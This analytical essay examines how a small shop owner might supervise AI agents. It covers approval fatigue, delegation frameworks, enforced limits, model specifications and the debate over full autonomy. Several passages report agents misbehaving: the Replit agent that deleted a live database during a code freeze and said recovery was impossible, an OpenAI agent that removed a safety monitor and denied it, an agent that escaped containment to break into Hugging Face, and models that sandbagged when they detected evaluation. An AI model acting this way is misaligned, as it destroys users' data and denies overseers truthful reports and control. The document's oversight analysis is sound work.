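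People don't seem to notice when the advice is bad, either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 participants, some of whom consulted an AI adviser with hidden instructions to promote a worse option. Those advisers raised the odds that people would prefer the worse option roughly five- to eightfold. On financial decisions, 79% to 87% of participants still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for an honest adviser. An owner's satisfaction with her agent is therefore poor evidence that it serves her well.

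Expertise helps people supervise an agent, but experts also get less done. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a company's data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's output, and they finished less. A business that judges its supervisors by how much work they complete will push them to delegate more.

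Despite these results, human judgment still helps, most of all when the question depends on people's own wishes or on facts that the agent lacks. The car-parts merchants, for example, beat their stock tool on newer products. In auto mode's typical miss, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to, which the user can judge better than any model.

### Control, or only a name to blame

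A person controls an agent if she would notice a bad action in time and could then stop it. Approving long runs of similar actions doesn't give her control because she won't notice the bad ones. An employee who clicks through 200 refunds a day does little to protect customers, but her name is in the log next to each refund. This puts her in the "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for an automated system's failures despite having little control over it. Approving a few important decisions can give her control if the screen shows their effects, for example with a preview of the week's roster.

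A person watching an agent work can control it while it is slow enough to follow and she has few others to watch. Beyond that, she can only shut it off, and she has to learn of the emergency from another source first. Reviewing the agent's decisions afterwards gives her little control over them, except those she can undo. It can give her a lot of control over later decisions if she has the power to change the agent's rules, but without that power she can only explain what went wrong.

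Businesses can measure whether their reviewers are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also recommend that reviewers write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, regularly do the task without the agent, and have nothing to gain from approving. Most of these ideas come from research on older kinds of automation. Some also let employers monitor their staff for other purposes.

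The shop's owner will always have a stake in the profits, but she could easily take the other measures. Once a month, she could write the roster by hand before opening the agent's version. She could also ask an employee to slip an obviously false claim into the refunds waiting for her approval. If she approves it, she should recheck the others she approved that week.

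## What design would let an agent manage a task responsibly?

Even a careful owner can check only a small part of her agent's work, so most safeguards have to be in place before the agent acts. The owner's first step is to decide what to delegate.

### Choosing what to delegate

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for this decision. In the paper's account, delegation transfers responsibility as well as authority. Three of the eleven task properties it lists matter most for the shop. Criticality is how severe the consequences of failure would be, verifiability is how easily someone can check the result, and reversibility is how far they can undo its effects.

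| Task | Criticality | Verifiability | Reversibility | A sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of up to $100 with a receipt | Low | High, because the receipt and the policy usually settle it | The shop can pay a wrongly refused refund later, but may not get a mistaken payment back | The agent decides |
| Weekly roster | Moderate, or high if someone is exhausted | Rest days are easy to count, but fairness is harder to judge | Full until the week begins | The agent drafts it and the owner sees a preview |
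| Email to an employee about her injury | High | Low | None | The owner writes it |

The framework's rule of contract-first decomposition forbids delegating a piece of work until there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If a piece is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator splits it further. For example, "write a fair roster" is too vague to check, but the owner could split it into covering every shift, giving everyone a day off after six days, and sharing Saturday nights equally over three months. A short program can check each of those. The owner still decides who works on Christmas Eve, because that takes judgment.

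A task can go wrong even when every part of it passes its check. In the example of the careful owner, the agent kept to six scheduled days and filled the other three by arranging swaps. A program that counted only scheduled days would have approved that roster.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest skipping the full procedure for short, predictable tasks with little at stake. For tasks with serious consequences, they accept that the cost of monitoring an agent may make a person cheaper. If the owner needs half an hour a week to write the roster and twenty-five minutes to check the agent's version, delegating it saves her only five minutes a week.

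A manager also has to notice when an instruction is odd. The "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. According to Tomašev and colleagues, safety filters and system instructions define this zone for current AI systems, which comply unless a request triggers a hard prohibition. Such compliance is especially risky when agents pass work to one another. In the shop with three agents, the complaints agent recorded a customer's false claim of a sixty-day refund limit, and the refunds agent applied it like any other policy.

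Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough that they should challenge it or refer it to a person. They don't explain how to build this ability, which the agents in *Agents of Chaos* mostly lacked. An agent that asked too often would also bring back approval fatigue.

The framework would give an agent more authority as its record improves, starting with low spending caps and mandatory oversight. The paper acknowledges that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. The shop's agent doesn't choose its tasks, but most are easy, so a thousand correct refunds within the thirty-day limit are weak evidence of how it would handle a harder case, such as the fourth kettle to fail just after the limit.

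Choosing an agent's authority well helps with the tests of competence and boundaries, because it limits the agent to work it can do and someone can check. But it doesn't determine who is liable when a chain of agents makes a mistake.

### Liability along a chain

Suppose agent A delegates a task to agent B, which passes part of the work to agent C. Under the framework, B is accountable for the whole task it accepted. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims the loss from B, and B then claims it from C. A may be unable to monitor C directly, so B checks C's work and sends A a signed report.

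The person at the top of a long chain of agents can't reasonably audit every one. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority.

The second option would help the shop if the owner put a firebreak wherever an agent is about to change a policy. The complaints agent would then have to ask her before recording a sixty-day limit. The first option works only if a company or an insurer stands behind the agent. The framework suggests that agents post a financial bond before starting work, which somebody would have to fund. In the paper's sample bid, an agent offers to do a job for about $5 and posts a bond of 50 cents. That might discourage frivolous bids, but it wouldn't cover the cost of an $80 kettle or a broken wrist.

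Firebreaks could help with the tests of responsibility and redress if the contracts name people or companies that can pay. But the paper only proposes the framework and reports no trial of it. It also finds that common protocols for connecting agents lack important features the framework needs. A2A, which lets agents exchange tasks, accepts a task as complete without further verification. AP2, a payment protocol, lets an owner sign a mandate that caps an agent's spending, but it can't check the quality of the work and has no built-in way to recover a payment.

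The gap in active responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe also remains, because a contract can specify who pays for a bad roster without requiring anyone to check it before Monday.

### Stated limits and enforced limits

An agent can violate a limit that exists only in its instructions. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, he had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

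The instructions were clear, but the agent had access to the live database, and no technical control required Lemkin's consent before it made changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases. With that separation, an agent working on the development copy can ignore the same instructions without destroying live data.

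The shop's owner could enforce several kinds of limit outside the model.

| Limit | How it works in the shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can read sales records but can't open payroll | Misuse of the access that it does have |
| Spending cap | The payment system rejects any refund over $100 | Five $90 refunds to the same card |
| Verified identity | Only the owner's account can change the refund policy | A thief who has taken over her account |
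| Independent logs | The bank and the email provider keep their own records | Problems that nobody looks for |
| Undo | Payments wait for a day, and deleted files stay recoverable for a month | An email that the customer has already read |

The undo function and the logs have to work without the agent's cooperation. Lemkin recovered his data because he didn't rely on the agent's claim that it was gone.

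Caps are more useful if they also limit totals. Suppose the shop's agent makes 20 decisions a day and the only cap is $100 per refund. If every decision from Monday morning on was a mistaken refund, the agent could pay out $2,000 a day, or $12,000 before the owner checked the bank statement on Saturday night. A second cap of $300 a day would reduce the maximum loss to $1,800. The owner can calculate this maximum without knowing how the model works, and decide in advance whether she can afford it.

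When an agent delegates a task, it should pass on only the access that the next agent needs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest digital tokens that carry their own restrictions, such as read-only access to a single folder. Each agent in the chain could then narrow the access further. MCP, a widely used protocol for connecting models to tools, has no built-in way to do this, because it gives a caller either full use of a tool or none.

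Even narrow permissions leave the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks an agent with valid access into misusing it. Natalie had no access to Chris's email setup, but Ash did and reset it for her. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that would cancel an agent's access across the whole chain if monitoring software detected suspicious behaviour. A breaker can act while the owner is asleep, but only if the software detects the problem, and Ash's reset might have looked like ordinary maintenance.

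Enforced limits are more effective than any instruction at keeping an agent within its boundaries and letting people intervene. Independent records also help customers seek redress. But enforced limits mainly address the contingent failures in *Agents of Chaos*, and they don't improve an agent's judgment. A payment system that blocks a $150 refund can't assess whether the agent was fair to refuse an $80 one. Enforcement can also fail, as OpenAI's containment did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

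### Independent certificates

A shop owner would struggle to test a supplier's promise that its agent asks before taking important steps. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. It would apply only to a particular model with specific prompts and tools in a specific environment.

To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. An outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit evaluator, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers could use the certificate to decide whether the agent would work well with theirs.

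A certificate at the approver level would give the shop independent evidence that the agent asks for approval in the situations the tests covered. It could also help establish what counts as being careful with AI, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider unsettled. If the owner gave a certified agent extra tools without having it retested, an injured employee would have a stronger case that the owner had been careless.

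Under the proposal, developers have to renew a certificate when an agent's specifications or environment change, though minor updates could go through a faster review. Memory makes this difficult because the shop's agent adds to its notes every day, and those notes affect its behaviour much as its prompts do. The developer would have to renew the certificate daily if each new note counted as a change, but if notes didn't count, the certificate would still be valid after the agent had written the note that led to the nine-day roster. Testers could avoid this problem by running the agent with months of accumulated notes, some of them false.

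A certificate shows how much an agent involves its user, not how safe or competent it is. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn revenue alone with one that needs a simple approval first. The second has less autonomy but similar risks. Good behaviour in a test also may not continue in the shop. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated or deliberately performed worse.

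### Teaching a model where its authority ends

An owner can't write a technical rule for every situation, so developers also train models to recognise when they need permission. OpenAI (2025) set out detailed rules for this in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave.

Those rules required the agent and its user to share a clear "scope of autonomy". The scope had to define which smaller goals the agent could pursue, which side effects were acceptable, and when the agent had to pause. The scope also needed a shutdown timer, after which the agent had to stop until someone confirmed a new scope. The agent couldn't start other agents, acquire resources or modify itself without explicit authorisation. Any agents it started had to work under the same scope and obey a request to stop.

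OpenAI suggested recording the scope in a partly structured form, with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time, so that software could check and enforce it. The shop's record might allow refunds of up to $100 each and $300 a day, forbid changes to pay, and expire at the end of the month. An expiry date is especially useful for ongoing work, because people may forget to stop it.

The document also ranked a developer's instructions above a user's and gave text from web pages or tools no authority by default. If the shop's customers chatted with the agent directly, they would be users and the business would be the developer, so a customer could ask for a refund but couldn't change the policy. The application labels the source of each message, but the model still has to act on those labels.

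OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Cornelißen reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that the new version's section on human oversight requires the model to remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring or shutdown.

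Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out a new rule against using delegation or indirect action to get around a restriction. The rule would apply to an agent that sent a customer a $150 voucher after the owner refused to approve a $150 refund. Mowshowitz is less happy that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level. This may make little practical difference because users could already authorise many side effects. But when an agent draws up a roster, the side effects fall mainly on employees, who don't give the agent its instructions and have no say in whether the principle applies.

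Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. Under it, Claude should act as a highly ethical and conscientious professional would, which includes staying within what people have asked for and authorised. Claude should be especially cautious before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. If another agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved the action. Claude should also be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority.

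Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. In many cases, both approaches should lead to the same result. OpenAI's 2025 rules let only the original user or developer expand the agent's scope, so Natalie couldn't have authorised the reset. Anthropic's warning about urgency applies to Aditya's case, in which he obtained 124 email records after claiming that time was running out.

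The approaches could lead to different results. Suppose the shop's agent learns at two in the morning that the manufacturer has recalled a kettle as a fire hazard, but the agent has no authority to email past customers. OpenAI's 2025 rules would require it to ask the owner and wait, because they allowed no exceptions, even for actions that seemed to be in the user's interest. An agent that relied on judgment might send the warning, which would be right if the recall was real but harmful if it was a hoax. Anthropic's constitution also favours caution, so Claude might wait as well. The owner could avoid the dilemma by authorising the agent in advance to send safety warnings about recalls that appear on an official website.

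### Does the training carry over?

These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

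In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues used older Claude models to study which kinds of training carry over to new situations. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. This is encouraging because advising is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits.

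If the same pattern holds for managing a shop, a developer who trains an agent on thousands of refund requests may get one that respects refund limits but still writes a nine-day roster. Training that covers the reasons for limits might work better. However, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and says that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His warning is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods worked better than others but did not find one that always works.

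Failures of restraint can also affect people who never agreed to deal with an agent. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had acted against outsiders during a test. Trained restraint is still valuable because it can help in situations nobody anticipated, where no technical limit would stop the agent. It helps an agent meet the tests of competence and boundaries, but an owner can't inspect it the way she can inspect a spending cap. She should therefore assume that the agent's training might fail when she decides how much it could lose or damage.

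### What it means for people to be in control

A shop could have all these safeguards without anyone understanding how they work together. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for control that apply to the whole arrangement of people and machines. It develops them mainly for the debate about autonomous weapons but also discusses self-driving cars.

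The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The second, tracing, requires its actions to be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and how it may affect others. That person must also recognise that others may justifiably hold them responsible.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An owner who reads none of the rosters may still meet both if she has set good rules, tested the agent and arranged for an alert when someone is due to work too many days.

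The nine-day roster fails the tracking condition because the agent responded to the wage target but not to the employee's need for rest. The owner could test for this failure by changing one fact at a time. The next roster should give an employee time off if she tells the agent that the employee has already worked six days, but it should stay the same if she changes only the employee's name.

To satisfy the tracing condition, the owner needs to know that the agent keeps notes about her staff, that some may be wrong, and that they affect who works when. She doesn't need to understand neural networks. If she named an employee "AI supervisor" without showing that person the notes, the employee wouldn't meet the condition. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against putting people in a moral crumple zone like this.

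Tracking is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. If an owner wants to refuse as many refunds as possible, an agent that helps her is responding to her reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the agent to respond to moral reasons, so helping her cheat customers wouldn't count as tracking. But in less obvious cases, someone has to decide what is fair before an engineer can test whether the agent responds to it.

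Meaningful control mainly serves the tests of intervention and responsibility. It doesn't guarantee redress, because the person in control may be unable to pay.

### When is a review worth its cost?

The owner still has to decide which of the agent's decisions to review before they take effect. The following rule is only an illustration, with invented figures, and doesn't come from any of the works above. A review is worth its cost when:

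p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, and d is the share of wrong decisions that the owner catches when she reviews them. L is the loss from a wrong decision that she doesn't catch, and c is the cost of a review. Multiplying p, d and L gives the average loss that one review prevents.

Suppose the agent gets 2% of refund decisions wrong, the owner catches 60% of the errors she reviews, and each review costs $3 of her time. A review is worth its cost if a wrong decision could lose more than 3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6) = $250. If fatigue reduces her detection rate to 20%, the threshold rises to 3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.2) = $750. She should then review fewer decisions or take a break.

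On these figures, reviewing a routine $100 refund isn't worthwhile, because it costs $3 and prevents an average loss of $1.20. But the 2% error rate is an average. If the agent is wrong about 10% of unusual claims, the threshold for reviewing those falls to $50 while the owner is alert. So it would make sense to send her an $80 claim about a kettle that failed just after the limit, and let the agent handle a $200 return with a valid receipt.

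Being able to undo a decision reduces L, the loss from a mistake. If the owner could recover 80% of a mistaken $500 payment, she would lose $100, and a review would no longer be worthwhile. She could estimate p, the chance that a decision is wrong, by checking a random sample of decisions against receipts and bank records. She could estimate d, the chance that her review catches a mistake, from the share of planted errors she catches.

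The rule treats each error as separate, although one false note by the agent can cause many. For a single $80 refund, a review prevents an average loss of only 96 cents. But suppose any error comes from a false note that will affect 40 customers, and catching it now prevents all 40 mistakes. The loss is then $3,200, and the same review prevents an average loss of $38.40. The owner should therefore check some small decisions at random and read the agent's notes regularly, even if no single refund seems worth her time.

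The rule also leaves out fairness. If L includes only the shop's losses, a wrongly refused refund counts as a gain unless the customer complains or stops shopping there. Even if L includes customers' losses, the rule sends the owner mostly large refunds to review. A person would then rarely review claims from people who buy cheap goods, although $20 may matter more to one of them than $300 does to someone else.

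The rule also does not cover the duty to answer for a decision. An employee who has worked every Saturday night since March deserves an explanation, even if reviewing each roster would have cost more than it saved. The owner owes her a conversation with someone who can see the agent's records and change the roster, even if it takes half an hour and reveals no mistake.

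## Can any design justify removing human judgment altogether?

The shop's owner still makes a few decisions herself, such as who works on Christmas Eve and whether to refund a kettle that failed just after the refund deadline. A better agent might let her give those up too. Some researchers think nobody should build an agent that leaves people no control, because the danger grows as people give up more control. Others think people should make certain decisions themselves even if software would make them more accurately.

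### The case against full autonomy

The best-known case for keeping people in control comes from Mitchell and colleagues, four researchers at Hugging Face who argued in February 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They used product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports to list fourteen values that agents can serve or damage, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, then considered how each is affected as the model controls more of the program. They concluded that more autonomy raises risk for nine of the values and brings both benefits and risks for the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability).

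Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At the lower levels of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can run, so they can build in protections, such as blocking contact with outsiders.
2. An agent that can write and run its own code beyond preset limits may get around those protections in ways nobody foresaw.
3. The resulting harm could include deaths, and one failure can lead to others. For example, an attacker who hijacks an agent to steal private information can use it to damage the owner's reputation and find more victims.
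4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit, while agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.
5. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

Mitchell and colleagues end their paper with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. This is a good reason to keep people in charge when a single mistake could be catastrophic, but a weaker reason to have them approve refunds. It also depended on people having independent systems to compare. An officer who could see only the faulty display would have been no more able to catch the error than an owner who reads only her agent's summary.

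### Would it justify a ban?

Rising risk is a reason for caution, but a ban needs a stronger argument. A delivery van is more dangerous at sixty miles an hour than at twenty, but governments set speed limits instead of banning vans. The case for a ban therefore depends on step 4. The paper's appendix lists benefits of full autonomy, including "complete automation of complex processes". Mitchell and colleagues could reply that an agent with a fixed set of functions would provide nearly as much benefit. That is probably true in a shop, where paying a refund doesn't require new code, but it is less clear in software engineering, where the job is to write and run code.

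The paper also defines full autonomy in two ways. In its table of levels, any model that creates and runs new code qualifies, but in the text the code must also go "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that can run its programs only inside a sealed-off test environment meets only the table's definition. Programmers use fully autonomous agents in that sense every day, although Lassiter and Bent state in their September 2026 review that such agents are not yet in operation. A ban based on the table would therefore prohibit ordinary programming tools. The text's definition is easier to defend as the basis for a ban, because it is hard to think of a task that requires an agent with no limits at all.

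Even the narrower ban would be hard to apply, because it covers what an agent can do as well as what its developers intended. OpenAI had set limits on the agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems, but the agent got past them, so a developer can't comply just by setting limits. Mitchell and colleagues call for new methods to verify that agents can't override the limits people set, and the break-in suggests developers should use such methods before giving a capable agent dangerous tools.

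The broader claim, that risk rises with the control people cede, is less well supported. The fourteen ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and one doesn't match its explanation. Mitchell and colleagues rate the risks of humanlike behaviour as increasing with autonomy, but explain that agents at every level carry them. The claim also depends on people having used the control they gave up. When users of Claude Code handed most of their approvals to a classifier, they lost little protection, because they had been approving most dangerous commands anyway.

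Mitchell and colleagues compare more autonomous agents with less autonomous ones, but the owner also has to compare the more autonomous ones with a tired person doing the same work. They accept that mood, hunger and lack of sleep make people inconsistent but don't affect software. They also mention the view that powerful AI could counterbalance human error and irrationality, but reply only that people should always keep some control.

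The later paper *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reaches the same conclusion as Mitchell and colleagues, although it cites Riesen's moral defence of autonomous weapons. Feng and colleagues cite the call for a ban but propose certifying agents. The proof of the Accountability Horizon theorem fails, so the theorem can't provide a precise threshold for a ban. On balance, Mitchell and colleagues' argument supports a ban on agents without enforced limits, but it doesn't show that a person has to judge every case an agent handles within its limits.

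### Are some decisions owed to a person?

Suppose the shop's agent became so good at judging when to dismiss an employee that experienced managers who studied the records agreed with every dismissal it recommended. An employee might still feel entitled to have a person decide.

European law partly supports her. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects on them are significant. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticizes the lack of guidance on what counts as significant and on how to judge the quality of a human review afterwards. Losing a job would presumably count, but the right does little for the employee if the reviewer just clicks "confirm".

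People usually defend human judgment by arguing that humans catch mistakes that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect this defence to weaken as machines improve, so they look for one that doesn't depend on accuracy. They propose role-reversibility, the idea that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a defendant, for example, knows that they could one day be on trial too. By this standard, they suggest, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots also stand trial as defendants.

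Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. Software can still be lenient. Luna overlooked most of its employee's late arrivals, but it had lost track of its own rule, so it can't have weighed the rule against her circumstances. An agent with both the rule and her circumstances in its records could still recommend a second chance, and she would keep her job whether or not that counts as mercy.

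Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in different ways. One such end might be to stop judges from favouring people like themselves. Role-reversibility can discourage this, but testing software on pairs of cases that differ only in the defendant's background might work better. This is a good reply to the claim that only a human can judge fairly, but it is less convincing for mercy, because people would have to agree on who deserves mercy before anyone could write a test for it.

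Role-reversibility also fits the workplace poorly. It depends on the equality of citizens, and its main example is the criminal jury. A shop employee can't dismiss the owner, yet few people would say this alone makes the owner's decisions illegitimate. The theory is therefore a better argument for keeping human jurors than for keeping human managers.

Other legal scholars doubt the case for a right to a human decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains that Huq finds each possible justification inadequate and would instead give people a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers motives ranging from accuracy to dignity and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts".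 He argues that the law should find other ways to foster human agency because keeping humans in the loop is no longer enough.

A right to a better decision is useful only if someone can tell which decision was better. The owner can check a refund against the receipt and the policy, but nobody finds out how a dismissed employee would have done if she had stayed. Even the experienced managers who agreed with the agent could judge only from the same records, which might not show that she was caring for a sick parent.

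Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the argument that machines must be an improvement because people decide so badly. They point out that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) takes the middle position that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context.

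The middle position works well for the shop. Many people are happy to deal with software for part of a process. In the Philippine hiring experiment, most applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, although human recruiters still decided whom to hire. A shop with two employees might dismiss someone once in several years, so making that decision herself adds little to the owner's work. The employee can explain her side to someone who can change the outcome, and can challenge that person later. For this to work, the owner has to be willing to change her mind, but she doesn't have to be a better judge than the agent.

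### Governing people and completing tasks

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG surveyed a panel of 29 experts, and 72% agreed that governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. Marwala disagreed, and Walsh took a view in between. Medsker and Virmani take a position close to the majority's in AIhub.

This was a poll of 29 people's opinions, and much depends on what "treats" means. Governance that lets a business blame its agent should be rejected, as Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot was. But a spending cap is useful because it also treats an agent as something that makes decisions without approval.

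BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) cites a global study in which 10% of organisations had handed decision-making powers to AI, and respondents expected the figure to reach 35% in three years. BCG warns that organisations tend to give a successful agent more autonomy or new abilities without a full review. The shop's owner could easily do this by letting the agent decide on pay after it has handled refunds well for a year.

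In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how far such delegation should go. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that, just as it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that software drives more safely, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse to let AI prevent disasters if it could do so better than anyone.

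The report linked this outlook to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

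Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused Axios of blurring the difference between an AI system that governs society and one that completes a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei would consider slowing or stopping some uses of AI to limit job disruption or to keep AI from developing more powerful systems by itself.

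Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply didn't address his earlier remarks. Not all of those remarks contradict the reply, since a life-critical case could be a single task such as driving. It is less clear whether the reply is consistent with his earlier suggestion, in November 2024, that AI systems could one day lead research groups and give orders to the humans in them.

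Managing a shop has the same difficulty. Paying a refund is a task, but deciding who works every Saturday night or who keeps a job governs people on a small scale. Amodei's appeal to democratic processes doesn't settle such cases, because employees rarely elect their managers. A manager's authority depends on the employment contract, the law, and the employee's chance to object or leave. An agent could operate within all of these only if employees can take their objections to a person with the power to act on them.

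Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. It is fair to judge any company by whether its products match its statements about human control, including Anthropic, whose auto mode lets a model approve most of a coding agent's actions. The shop's employee needs to be able to get a bad roster changed, and she can't learn whether that is possible from any executive's opinion about free will.

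### What driverless cars show

Driverless cars are the best test of the argument for handing control to software, because they have already replaced a person's continuous control of something dangerous. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo's taxis, which operate in several American cities, had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse.

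Those are the company's own figures, but an independent study found a similar result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covering about 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Still, differences in counting probably don't explain all of a gap this large.

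Waymo's advantage varied widely by city, which a single average would have hidden. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports a crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco.

Averages can also hide situations that the software handles badly. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in a separate incident. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction, and the changes Waymo made afterwards had not solved the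 problem.

Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The regulator acted anyway, which was reasonable because workers on foot may be standing behind the cones. It left the cars on city streets, where Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other cities too. The regulator could bar the cars from the one kind of road where they had a known fault until Waymo showed that it had fixed it, instead of banning them entirely or accepting everything they did.

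This weakens the argument that good statistics make it irrational for people to keep control. Waymo's record is a strong reason to let its software drive on the streets where people have measured it. It is a much weaker reason to trust the same software at a freeway construction site, and almost no reason to trust other software to run a company.

Waymo also kept some human judgment. Remote staff help when a car gets into difficulty, and Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that the result is "highly automated" rather than autonomous. Passengers choose the destination, the company chooses where to offer rides, and the regulator decides which roads are allowed. The software took over a great deal of judgment, in steering, braking and the split-second decisions they require, but it did not take over the management of the transport service.

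### Could a shop meet the same conditions?

Five features of Waymo's service make it defensible to have no driver. A refund agent has some of them, while a shop manager like Luna, or an office agent that handles a department's email, files and purchases, has fewer.

| Condition | Waymo | A refund agent with a $100 cap | A shop manager or office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain | Particular cities and kinds of road | Yes, if the payment system enforces the cap | Rarely, because new kinds of work keep turning up |
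| Measured outcomes | Crashes per mile, compared with human drivers | Partly, because the owner can check payments but may never hear about wrong refusals | Sales and costs, but seldom fairness or bad advice |
| One answerable operator | Waymo runs the service and maintains the software | The shop answers to customers, while other companies control the software | The business answers, often with less control over the software |
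| Remote help | Trained support staff | The owner, if she is awake | Whoever the agent contacts, if it recognises the problem |
| A regulator that can withdraw permission | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | None that licenses refund agents | None for managing in general, though inspectors can enforce particular laws |

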